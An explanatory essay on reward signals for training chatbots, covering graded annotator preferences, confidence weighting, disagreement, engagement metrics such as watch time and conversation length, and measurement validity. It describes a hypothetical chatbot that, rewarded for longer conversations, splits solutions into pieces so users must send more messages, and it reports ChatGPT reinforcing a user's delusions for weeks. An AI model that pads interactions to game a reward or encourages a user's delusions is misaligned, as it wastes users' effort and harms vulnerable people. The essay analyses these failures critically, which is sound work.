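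*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team removed the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. This is probably because a reward model trained on enough comparisons can learn how much better one response is from how consistently people choose it. The team also renamed the lowest rating "marginally better", dropping the word "unsure".

They still used the ratings to filter the data, training only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". If an annotator correctly preferred the sound proof but hesitantly called it "marginally better", that pair would be left out of training.

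### Graded preferences in the HelpSteer datasets

Clear instructions can separate strength from certainty to some extent. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave annotators written rules for three levels of strength. If one answer is correct and the other isn't, the correct one is "much better". "Slightly better" is for answers that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well, where the difference is minor or a matter of taste. Annotators were also told to search the internet when they weren't sure about a fact. Under these rules, an annotator who finds the error in the proof has to report a large difference, and one who sees only a typo has to report a small one. (Someone who feels strongly about style also has to report a small one.)

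The researchers numbered the levels 1 to 3 and compared three ways of training a reward model. The first ignored strength, and the second used the number as a margin. The third, which they called the scaled loss, multiplied the ordinary penalty by it. These are the penalties for a pair rated "much better" (m = 3):

| Training penalty | Score gap of 0.5 | Score gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.05 |
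| With margin | 2.58 | 0.69 |
| Scaled | 1.42 | 0.15 |

At a gap of 3, the margin version still has a substantial penalty, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The scaled version has little penalty left. Scaling has the same effect as including the pair three times in the data, so it determines how much the pair counts but doesn't specify how large the gap should be.

On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin versions both scored 91.5 and the scaled version scored 92.7. When the researchers started from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. Wang and colleagues infer that scaling makes the best use of information about preference strength. But scaling would also help if the strength ratings mainly showed which labels were reliable, because the reward model would then train on the most reliable pairs more often. Scaling also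 didn't clearly help when the researchers trained a chatbot directly with DPO. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the three versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7.

Three to five people rated each pair. The researchers averaged the three ratings closest to each other, which removes careless outliers but can also discard the only correct rating. Suppose four people compare the proofs. One spots the error and rates the correct proof "much better", while the other three miss it and rate the wrong proof "slightly better". The researchers would keep the three matching ratings, and the dataset would record a slight preference for the wrong proof.

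The researchers also discarded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, calling them "low-confidence preferences". An average near zero can equally mean that everyone was confident the difference was small. All the filtering together raised a measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878. This increase shows little about the quality of the labels, because deleting ratings that disagree raises agreement whether or not those ratings were mistaken.

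*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale and the scaled loss with a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs. Annotators from the company Scale AI rated the general, science and coding pairs, and mostly chose "better" in one direction or the other. Annotators from another company, Translated, rated the pairs in other languages, and their ratings clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts, taken from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier and produced more similar answers.

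Neither explanation fits all the ratings. Scale AI's annotators had also rated the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference pairs, and those ratings clustered around zero too. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their ratings did not cluster around zero. Whatever the cause, the scaled loss gives "better" twice the weight of "slightly better", so a difference in rating habits would change how much each group of annotators influences the reward model.

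### What psychologists know about confidence

If ratings partly measure certainty, it matters how well people judge their own certainty. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish between sensitivity (how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their mistakes) and bias (how confident they tend to be overall). They also discuss calibration. A well-calibrated person who says they are 80% sure is right about 80% of the time, but most people are overconfident.

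One of their examples is a woman who gets 60% of general knowledge questions right. She says she is 90% sure whenever she is right and 80% sure whenever she is wrong. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. Her score is 0.26. It would improve to 0.24 if she said "60%" every time, even though her confidence would no longer show which answers were wrong. A developer who tested her on some questions with known answers would learn that she is wrong whenever she says she is 80% sure.

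Without such a test, a developer might give more weight to confident people. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) found that people who were more confident than others on one task tended to be more confident on other tasks, with most correlations between 0.21 and 0.39. Some of that could reflect ability, but *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* (2025) adjusted the difficulty so that people got about 71 or 72% right on both a perception task and a memory task, and their confidence on one was still closely correlated with their confidence on the other.

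*Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (2024) tested 3,410 people on their phones and found a correlation of 0.05 between average confidence and average accuracy. Difficulty varied between people, which may have evened out their accuracy and hidden a stronger link. Owning an Apple device instead of an Android one had a correlation of 0.07 with confidence and no detectable relationship with accuracy.

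This kind of bias affects preference ratings directly. Fleming and Lau point out that on a scale from "sure A" to "sure B", people with a confident temperament use the ends more and the middle less. A scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" has the same structure, so two annotators with identical opinions could fill it in differently, and the scaled loss would give the more confident one up to three times the influence.

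Confidence also depends on how easily an answer comes to mind, which psychologists call fluency. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* (2024) explains that quick, easy answers produce a strong feeling of being right, and that people are usually less confident after taking longer. The effect may have limits, as *The Impact of Item Difficulty on Judgment of Confidence* (2023) describes a study in which fluency raised confidence on easy items but made no significant difference on hard ones.

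A developer who asks annotators how sure they are is still partly measuring effort, because people judge their certainty partly by the effort they have just made. An annotator could feel sure of a wrong proof because it is clearly written, or doubt a correct one because the prose is clumsy.

Confidence still contains useful information about choices between simple options. In Sepulveda and colleagues' snack experiment, people were more confident when the two snacks differed more in value to them. *Evidence or Confidence* pooled data from several similar studies and found that people's confident choices matched their earlier ratings of the options much more closely than their unconfident choices did. Confident choices were also about half a second faster, even among choices with similar differences in value, so confidence provided information about a choice beyond the size of that difference.

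This account may leave out how well people know what each option is worth to them. Lee and Coricelli (2020) argue in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* that a choice is hard if the options are close in value or if the person is uncertain about those values. The proofs are hard to compare because people are uncertain about their values, but a confidence rating alone doesn't distinguish this uncertainty from closeness in value.

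People also can't detect all of the noise in their own choices. Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, found that people represented the options' values more precisely for some choices than for others. This variation made choices less consistent but did not affect reported confidence. An annotator may therefore produce worse labels on a bad day without feeling less confident.

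### Why annotators disagree

Developers can ask several people and use their level of agreement instead of relying on one person's confidence. Suppose three of five annotators choose A and two choose B. The answers may be almost equally good, the better one may be hard to identify, or the annotators may want different things from an answer. Wang and colleagues excluded pairs with large disagreements from HelpSteer3-Preference because the task was probably too subjective or annotators had missed something important. Developers need an expert when annotators have missed something, but an expert's vote on a subjective task only adds another opinion.

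Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless everybody had reported a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

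The researchers then read a sample of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. One pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
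| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, but the difference in length could lead a reader in a hurry to strongly prefer the second and another reader to prefer the first.

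Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in taste, not mistakes. I think that is broadly right for these pairs, though the evidence has gaps. Their definition of disagreement left out pairs with only slight preferences, where small differences in quality would have been a common cause. They also had to infer the causes by reading the responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so it is easy to name length as a cause even when annotators had something else in mind.

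Disagreement over errors needs to be treated separately from disagreement over taste. If one annotator in four prefers short answers, the developer has learned something about how tastes vary, but if one in four has noticed that a response is false, the developer should want that annotator's judgment to override the majority's.

Small score gaps from an ordinary reward model don't identify contested pairs, the ones people are divided about. When Zhang and colleagues compared contested pairs in MultiPref with uncontested ones, the contested pair had the smaller gap only about 46% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help.

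They therefore trained a reward model to predict both the average score for each response and how much that score varies between people. For each annotator, a difference of less than 0.5 between the scores of two responses counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and more than 1.5 as a significant one. Suppose the average difference is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, about 79% of people would call it a tie. If it is 2, only 20% would, and 45% would significantly prefer one response. The average alone would not distinguish these cases. The new model predicted more disagreement for contested pairs than for others about 62% of the time, and it was as good as the ordinary model at predicting which response people preferred.

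This ambiguity also affects the ResponseRank experiments, in which agreement between annotators improved the reward model more than stated strength did. Agreement could have helped because it identified correct labels, uncontroversial ones or large differences.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest separating some of these cases by asking the same people again. If annotators contradict their own earlier answers, or change them when the wording or order changes, some of the disagreement is noise. If they give the same answers every time but disagree with each other, they probably have different preferences. This test is less reliable on hard questions, because a person can miss the same error twice.

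### When to weight labels by confidence

Weighting by confidence makes most sense as a correction for wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w, the probability that the recorded label shows the true preference and not its opposite. If the model being trained gives a probability p that the true preference matches the label, then

P(recorded label) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

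If w is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If w is 0.5, the label contains no information and the comparison has no effect. Below 0.5, the method treats the label as more likely to be backwards than correct.

This formula separates certainty from strength. Suppose people who could check a proof properly would prefer the correct one 98% of the time, but the annotators' labels are reliable only 60% of the time. The correct proof then gets 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 60%, of the labels. A Bradley-Terry model that treated all those labels as reliable would learn a score gap of 0.39. A model given w = 0.6 could recover the true gap of 3.89 from enough such comparisons. With the Llama 2 margin, by contrast, unsure annotators could only make the gap smaller.

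Finding w is hard. An annotator's stated confidence is usually too poorly calibrated to use, and a mistaken annotator can be very sure. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that a weight near 0.5 can come from a genuine tie or from other sources of unreliability, so even a correct w doesn't show why a label is uninformative.

Some methods take the confidence from an AI model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a small model to label the pairs and gives more weight to those it is confident about. The method works better when the small model is a Bradley-Terry model. That model's confidence depends only on the gap between its scores, so the same number represents both preference strength and certainty. It cannot represent uncertainty about whether one proof is much better or much worse than the other.

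Weighting by confidence goes wrong when a developer treats the weight as a measure of importance. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) converts researchers' confidence into a weight for evaluating predictions:

weight = 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the stated probability that the first option is better. An annotator who is 60% sure about the proofs would give that pair a weight of 0.2, and one who is 99% sure about the typo would give that pair a weight of 0.98. If a developer used the same weights in training, the typo would count almost five times as much as the broken proof. Serious errors in medicine, law or mathematics are often the hardest to spot, so a chatbot trained this way could end up with excellent spelling and unreliable proofs.

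The same paper calls the confidence left after averaging several judgements a "preference-strength statistic". If one judge is 90% sure of A and another is 90% sure of B, the average is 50% and the statistic is zero, although neither judge thinks the options are equal.

A developer can also respond to low confidence by having the pair examined more closely. *CAMEL* (2026) treats an AI judge's confidence as a measure of how difficult a pair is. The judge first gives a quick verdict, and if the probabilities of its two possible verdicts are close, it reconsiders before giving a final one. Similarly, a developer could send pairs that human annotators are unsure about to an expert or a second annotator, and let those pairs keep their full weight once they are settled.

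To do this, the developer needs to know what the annotator was doubtful about. *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* (2021) asked people separately which of two snacks they preferred, how sure they were and how much they had thought about the choice. An annotation form could add a fourth question about how much the difference would matter if the annotator's choice is correct. An annotator comparing the two proofs could then answer that the difference matters "a great deal" but that they are "not very sure" of their choice, and the developer would know to send the pair to a mathematician.

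## Time spent in feeds and chatbots as a sign of satisfaction

Most people who use a video site or a chatbot never fill in an annotation form to say what they think, but the company knows how long they stayed. Several companies have treated that time as a sign of satisfaction, and some have trained their systems to increase it.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In a later account of its recommendation system, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on one video after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match, but each click still counts as a view.

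In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, and in October it announced the same change for search results. The new target was the length of the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube wrote that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It added that longer viewing creates more opportunities for revenue.

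Views immediately fell by 20%, while viewing time rose. Watch time is the better measure for the tennis fan, who abandons the bedroom commentary after a few seconds and watches 20 minutes of highlights. The fan can easily leave a bad video, so staying is some evidence of satisfaction.

But the same account concedes that "not all watchtime is equal", since people sometimes stay up late watching random videos. The company therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and measuring "valued watchtime", which includes only time spent on videos rated four or five. Someone who watches 40 minutes of clips they rate at two stars and a 15-minute tutorial they rate at five has a watch time of 55 minutes and a valued watch time of 15. Most people don't answer the surveys, so a model predicts their ratings, and the company checks the predictions against survey answers kept out of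 the training data. Arab News reports that the satisfaction measure was meant to prevent the bad feelings that can follow hours of uninspired viewing.

Valued watch time combines endorsement with effort, so a 30-minute video rated five stars still counts twice as much as a 15-minute video with the same rating. YouTube also kept measuring total time. Fortune (2019) described two newer metrics, one for "quality watch time" and the other for all the time people spent on the site.

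### A viewer with two sets of preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. In the paper's mathematical model, the platform aims only to make people happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from pursuing advertising money.

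The model gives each viewer an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the viewer watches the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. Its interest survives each video with probability q, and while it lasts, a video is worth v on average. Every video also costs W, the value of whatever else the viewer could be doing. Once the reflective self has lost interest, further videos bring no benefit but still cost W. This gives

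expected number of videos = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos watched while the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the extra videos the impulsive self adds. If the expected net value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

The table shows what happens when v = 2 and W = 1.

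| Feed | p | q | Videos per session | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes raise the session from 5 videos to 8. One makes the viewer better off and the other worse off, and the platform can't tell from session length which is which. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop watching, sessions will grow to 10 videos before the viewer suddenly quits.

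Content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, so appealing to impulse isn't always bad. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The viewer then does best when p is about 0.55, watching around 6 videos for a net value of 6.5. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.90, at 14.5 videos, but their net value is then zero. A platform that raised p to maximise session length would help the viewer at first, but would continue well past the point that is best for them.

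Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences, a philosophical assumption they did not test. But another assumption favors platforms. The model assumes that people can predict how much a visit will be worth, so nobody in it keeps returning to an app that leaves them worse off on average.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared a real feed with people's stated preferences. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a baseline reflecting that person's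 own choices. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

The table gives the difference between the engagement-based ranking and the baseline, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Participant wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Participant wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
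| Author expresses anger (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Participant feels angry (all tweets) | +0.27 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Author expresses hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Participant's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking than with the chronological one. People also said they preferred the engagement-based selection of tweets overall, though only by a tiny margin. For political tweets, they said they preferred the chronological selection, contrary to what time spent would suggest.

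The study doesn't show that optimizing for time spent caused the anger. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, and only one of them was staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to consider tweets they might normally have scrolled past.

Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. People's stated preferences are better evidence of what they endorse, but a feed that satisfies them may still be bad for political debate.

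### Which engagement signals take effort

"Engagement" covers signals that have little in common. Liking, reposting or rating something takes only a tap. A click takes equally little effort, but it comes before the person has seen the content and mostly shows what they expected. Watching a video, lingering on a post, writing a reply and continuing a conversation are effort signals because they take time or mental work.

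In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that replies were a poor guide to what people value. They studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024, measuring how well each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, matched the values expressed in different sets of posts. The average rank correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed and −0.15 for posts the algorithm was more likely to promote.

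| What users did with a post | Correlation with stated values, Democrats | Correlation with stated values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted it | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked it | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to it | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replying takes the most work of the three and had the weakest connection with people's values. Yet X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People often reply to posts because they disagree with them, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which the algorithm shows users more of what they argue with. They haven't tested that mechanism, and they had few replies to study. Their data covered 961 engagement events from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, as in their overall figure, there were only about 65.

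Nobody has to put effort into replying to a stranger's post, so a reply shows that the person valued answering it, though not necessarily that they were glad to have seen it.

### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends and mentors. The researchers tried three ways of labelling a reply as good: the user continued the conversation, did not press the button that generates a different reply, or gave the reply a high star rating. In the simplest version of the first label, the last reply in every conversation counts as bad, regardless of its quality. For example, if a user says goodnight, the chatbot says it back and the user closes the app, the chatbot's goodnight is labelled bad.

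The researchers trained small reward models on these labels. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. In live tests, randomly chosen users got this system while others got the same chatbot without a reward model. With 12 million training examples, the reward model trained on the continuation label made conversations 51% longer, and the one trained on the retry label made them 21% longer. The larger increase from the continuation label is unsurprising, since the test measured almost exactly what that reward model had learned to predict.

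A separate 30-day test is more informative because it also measured retention, the share of new users still using the chatbot on a given later day. All figures are changes relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
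| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The one that predicted retries barely changed conversation length but produced twice the gain in retention (24.7% versus 12.1%). Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points. If those margins are standard errors, the difference is at least two standard errors and probably real. The continuation label still improved retention, and combining it with the retry label gave the best result.

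Conversation length also depended on factors unrelated to what the chatbot wrote. Delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. Using a reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the highest possible, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. That isn't strong evidence against ratings, because 84% of them were four stars, so the label contained little information.

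Chai's users were chatting for fun and could leave whenever they liked, so conversation length is about as reliable a sign of enjoyment there as it is anywhere. It is less reliable when people are asking a chatbot for help with their tax return.

### OpenAI's stated goals and its 2026 figures

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

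OpenAI repeated the commitment in January 2026, when it announced plans to test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." More answers mean more places for advertisements, so the promise matters more now than in 2025. But outsiders can't check whether OpenAI follows this policy without knowing what the training rewards.

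Companies now have reasons to show that people use their products less. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, settling claims that it had designed them to addict children. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published that October. Besides the average in the headline, OpenAI said that fewer than 2% of teenagers chatted for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

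The last figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because many of those conversations would have ended soon anyway. To find out how many, OpenAI would need to compare them with equally long conversations in which no reminder appeared. Short use isn't proof of a good experience either, since a teenager could have a harmful conversation in well under 15 minutes. Geo News also reports that the teenage version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders when Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested it. OpenAI disputes the testing.

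### Four messages or eleven

Suppose someone's spreadsheet shows an error and they ask a chatbot for help. Assistant A asks a sensible question, gets the formula right in its fourth reply, and the user leaves. Assistant B proposes several fixes that don't work, and the user pastes the same error message three more times before B's eleventh reply solves the problem.

A reward of one point per message gives A 4 points and B 11, so the worse assistant scores higher. B also scores higher under Chai's simplest continuation label, which marks every reply except the last as good (75% of A's replies and 91% of B's). In both conversations, the only reply marked as bad is the one that fixed the spreadsheet.

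Assistant C also solves the problem in its fourth reply. Its user is curious and sends seven more messages about how such formulas work.

| Evidence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Reply that solved the problem | 4th | 11th | 4th |
| Times the user repeated the question | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Next day | Returns with a new task | Doesn't return | Returns with a new task |

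All three assistants solved the problem, but B needed more replies than A or C. The repeated question is the clearest sign of struggle. C's user asked new questions after getting what they came for, so those seven messages are good evidence of interest.

One person's behaviour the next day is harder to interpret. They may stay away because their spreadsheet works, or return with the same error because it has broken again. But if a company randomly assigned thousands of people to the assistants, a difference in how many returned with new tasks would be informative.

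Rewarding short conversations would not solve the problem. It would rank A above C, although C's user got the same help and then learned something. An assistant that gave up after one reply would rank above all three.

### Goodhart's law and added effort

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody makes it a target. This applies to conversation length because it combines the effort users have to make with the effort they choose to make, and training can increase either.

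Suppose every user needs 3 messages to solve a problem. Satisfied users then send 3 more out of interest, and dissatisfied users send 1 more to complain. Conversations with satisfied users last 6 messages and the others last 4, so a developer who checks the data finds that length predicts satisfaction perfectly. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce longer conversations.

A chatbot can make conversations longer by becoming more interesting or by handing out the solution in small pieces. In the original data, every user needed 3 messages to get the solution, so a longer conversation could only mean a more satisfied user. If training leads the chatbot to split up the solution so that everyone needs 9 messages, and each user sends 1 more to complain, every conversation lasts 10 messages and nobody is satisfied. A reward for length is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it.

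People respond to such targets too. In 2012, YouTube said that some creators were deliberately making their videos longer, hoping to gain watch time. It warned them that this might not work, because viewers get bored with a comedy sketch that drags on. Viewers are free to leave, which limits how much a creator can gain from padding. The person with the broken spreadsheet is less free, since leaving means giving up on the fix, so a chatbot can make them do more work before they go.

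### When voluntary time is good evidence

There is still a serious argument for using time as a measure, because people who choose to spend time on something give up other uses of it, while ticking a box in a survey takes almost no effort. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists often trust behaviour more than stated preferences, which may fail to predict what people do or may reflect what they think a researcher wants to hear. For example, someone might say in a survey that they want documentaries but be happy watching football.

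Time spent is a sign of satisfaction when a person can leave without losing anything and actually decides to stay. C's user meets both conditions, but B's user fails the first. A viewer who keeps choosing the next video on impulse meets the first condition but not the second, because they never consider leaving. The Mozilla Foundation found that people watched "guilty pleasures" and clickbait on YouTube that they didn't want the site to recommend again.

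Even with no impulsive viewing, longer sessions mean happier viewers only if the value of each video stays the same. In the model from Kleinberg and colleagues, the formula for session length doesn't include that value, v. If the original feed in the table switched to videos that hold interest for longer (q = 0.875) but are worth only 1.5 each, sessions would grow from 5 videos to 8, while their net value would fall from 5 to 4.

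Time spent may be a better sign of satisfaction when it is measured over weeks instead of minutes, because returning to an app the next day is usually a more deliberate choice than letting the next video play. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Content that attracts clicks in the moment may reduce the time people spend watching later.

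But people can also come back to something that is harming them. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged his delusions that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Someone who believes that can't easily stop chatting, so he may have felt he had to keep coming back. Judged by session length, he would have been among ChatGPT's most satisfied users. When he realised what had happened, he tried to report the chatbot to OpenAI.

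## How to find out what a signal measures

A developer can test whether an effort signal reflects endorsement before building anything on it. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, since a signal that fails those may not be worth the more demanding ones. Two of the tests need no data, and the last requires training a model and measuring everything again.

### Stating the claim and the use

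The claim "reading time shows engagement" is hard to test because almost any result would fit it. A better claim is that when an annotator reads two answers to the same question, they spend longer on the one they find more useful, so we can give extra weight to labels where the difference in time is large. It specifies the people, the comparison, what reading time is meant to measure and how the measurement will be used, and it could be proved false.

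Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend defining a concept explicitly before choosing a way to measure it. They argue that AI researchers often skip this step, as in two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes in language models. Neither has a precise definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas and may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation counts.

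*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles introducing benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but only 53% gave evidence that it did. Even the 53% is generous, because it includes articles whose designers only suggested that their benchmark captured users' intentions better.

A signal can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Reading time, whatever causes it, is a reasonable basis for deciding how much to pay annotators per task, but a developer who wants to use it to reward a chatbot needs much stronger evidence. Wallach and colleagues argue that a measure shown to be valid in one context may not be valid in another, and that high-stakes uses call for a higher standard.

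Stating what a signal is supposed to measure before looking at the results stops a developer from deciding this afterward, but it provides no evidence that the signal actually measures that.

### Listing the rival causes

The next step is to write down everything else that could move the signal, and whether it would make the signal rise or fall with people's judgements. For reading time and judged usefulness, the list might begin like this:

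| Cause | Reading time | Judged usefulness | Correlation it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader values the answer | Longer | Higher | Positive |
| The answer has more words | Longer | Usually higher | Positive |
| The question calls for technical detail | Longer | Higher | Positive |
| The writing is confusing | Longer | Lower | Negative |
| The phone rings | Longer | Unchanged | None |

The claim predicts a positive correlation, but explanations based on length or technical detail predict one too, so finding it is weak evidence. A situation in which the predictions differ is more informative. For example, a developer could show some readers the same answer in a hard-to-read font. Reading time should barely change if it measures only how much people value the answer, but it should rise if it measures difficulty.

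Bean and colleagues give similar advice for benchmarks. They suggest testing formatting skill separately when a reasoning test also requires a model to write its answers in a strict format. The equivalent for reading time would be to time each annotator on a neutral text of known length to get that person's baseline reading speed.

A list like this covers only the causes somebody thought of. The effects of different causes can also cancel out. If readers linger over answers they like and also get stuck on confusing ones, the correlation between reading time and value could be zero even though value affects reading time.

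### Convergent and discriminant validity

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets two requirements for a psychological test. It should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity), and it should not agree too closely with measures of a different one (discriminant validity). The second requirement is easy to forget. A developer who finds that reading time correlates with how useful people rate an answer may not check whether reading time correlates even more strongly with how difficult they rate it.

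A classic example is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. It included parts on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising people's mental states. If these all measured one ability, people who did well on one part should have done well on the others. The correlations between the three parts averaged 0.28, but their correlations with three parts of a general test of mental alertness averaged 0.36, so there was little reason to think the test measured a separate social ability.

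Response time has a similar problem. In the MultiPref data, it tracked text length much more closely than it tracked agreement between annotators, which served as a proxy for preference strength.

Campbell and Fiske also warn that two measures can agree because they share a method. In one study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on several traits. Their ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Presumably the children's general impression of each classmate influenced every rating.

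Measures based on time also share a method. Reading time, time on a page and the number of fixations all increase with the length of a text, so they will correlate with one another whatever readers think of it. Better evidence would come from a method that doesn't depend on time, such as asking people what they would pay for the answer.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both requirements to AI benchmarks. For instance, scores on several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should converge to some degree if the benchmarks measure the same thing.

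These correlations can show that a signal tracks the wrong construct. A signal with the right correlations still needs an experiment, because correlations don't establish causation.

### How the meaning of pupil size changed

In 1960, the psychologists Eckhard Hess and James Polt reported that people's pupils widened when they looked at pictures that interested them. Women's pupils widened more than men's at a picture of a baby, for example, and men's widened more at a picture of a nude woman. Pupil size seemed to be a measure of interest that people couldn't easily fake.

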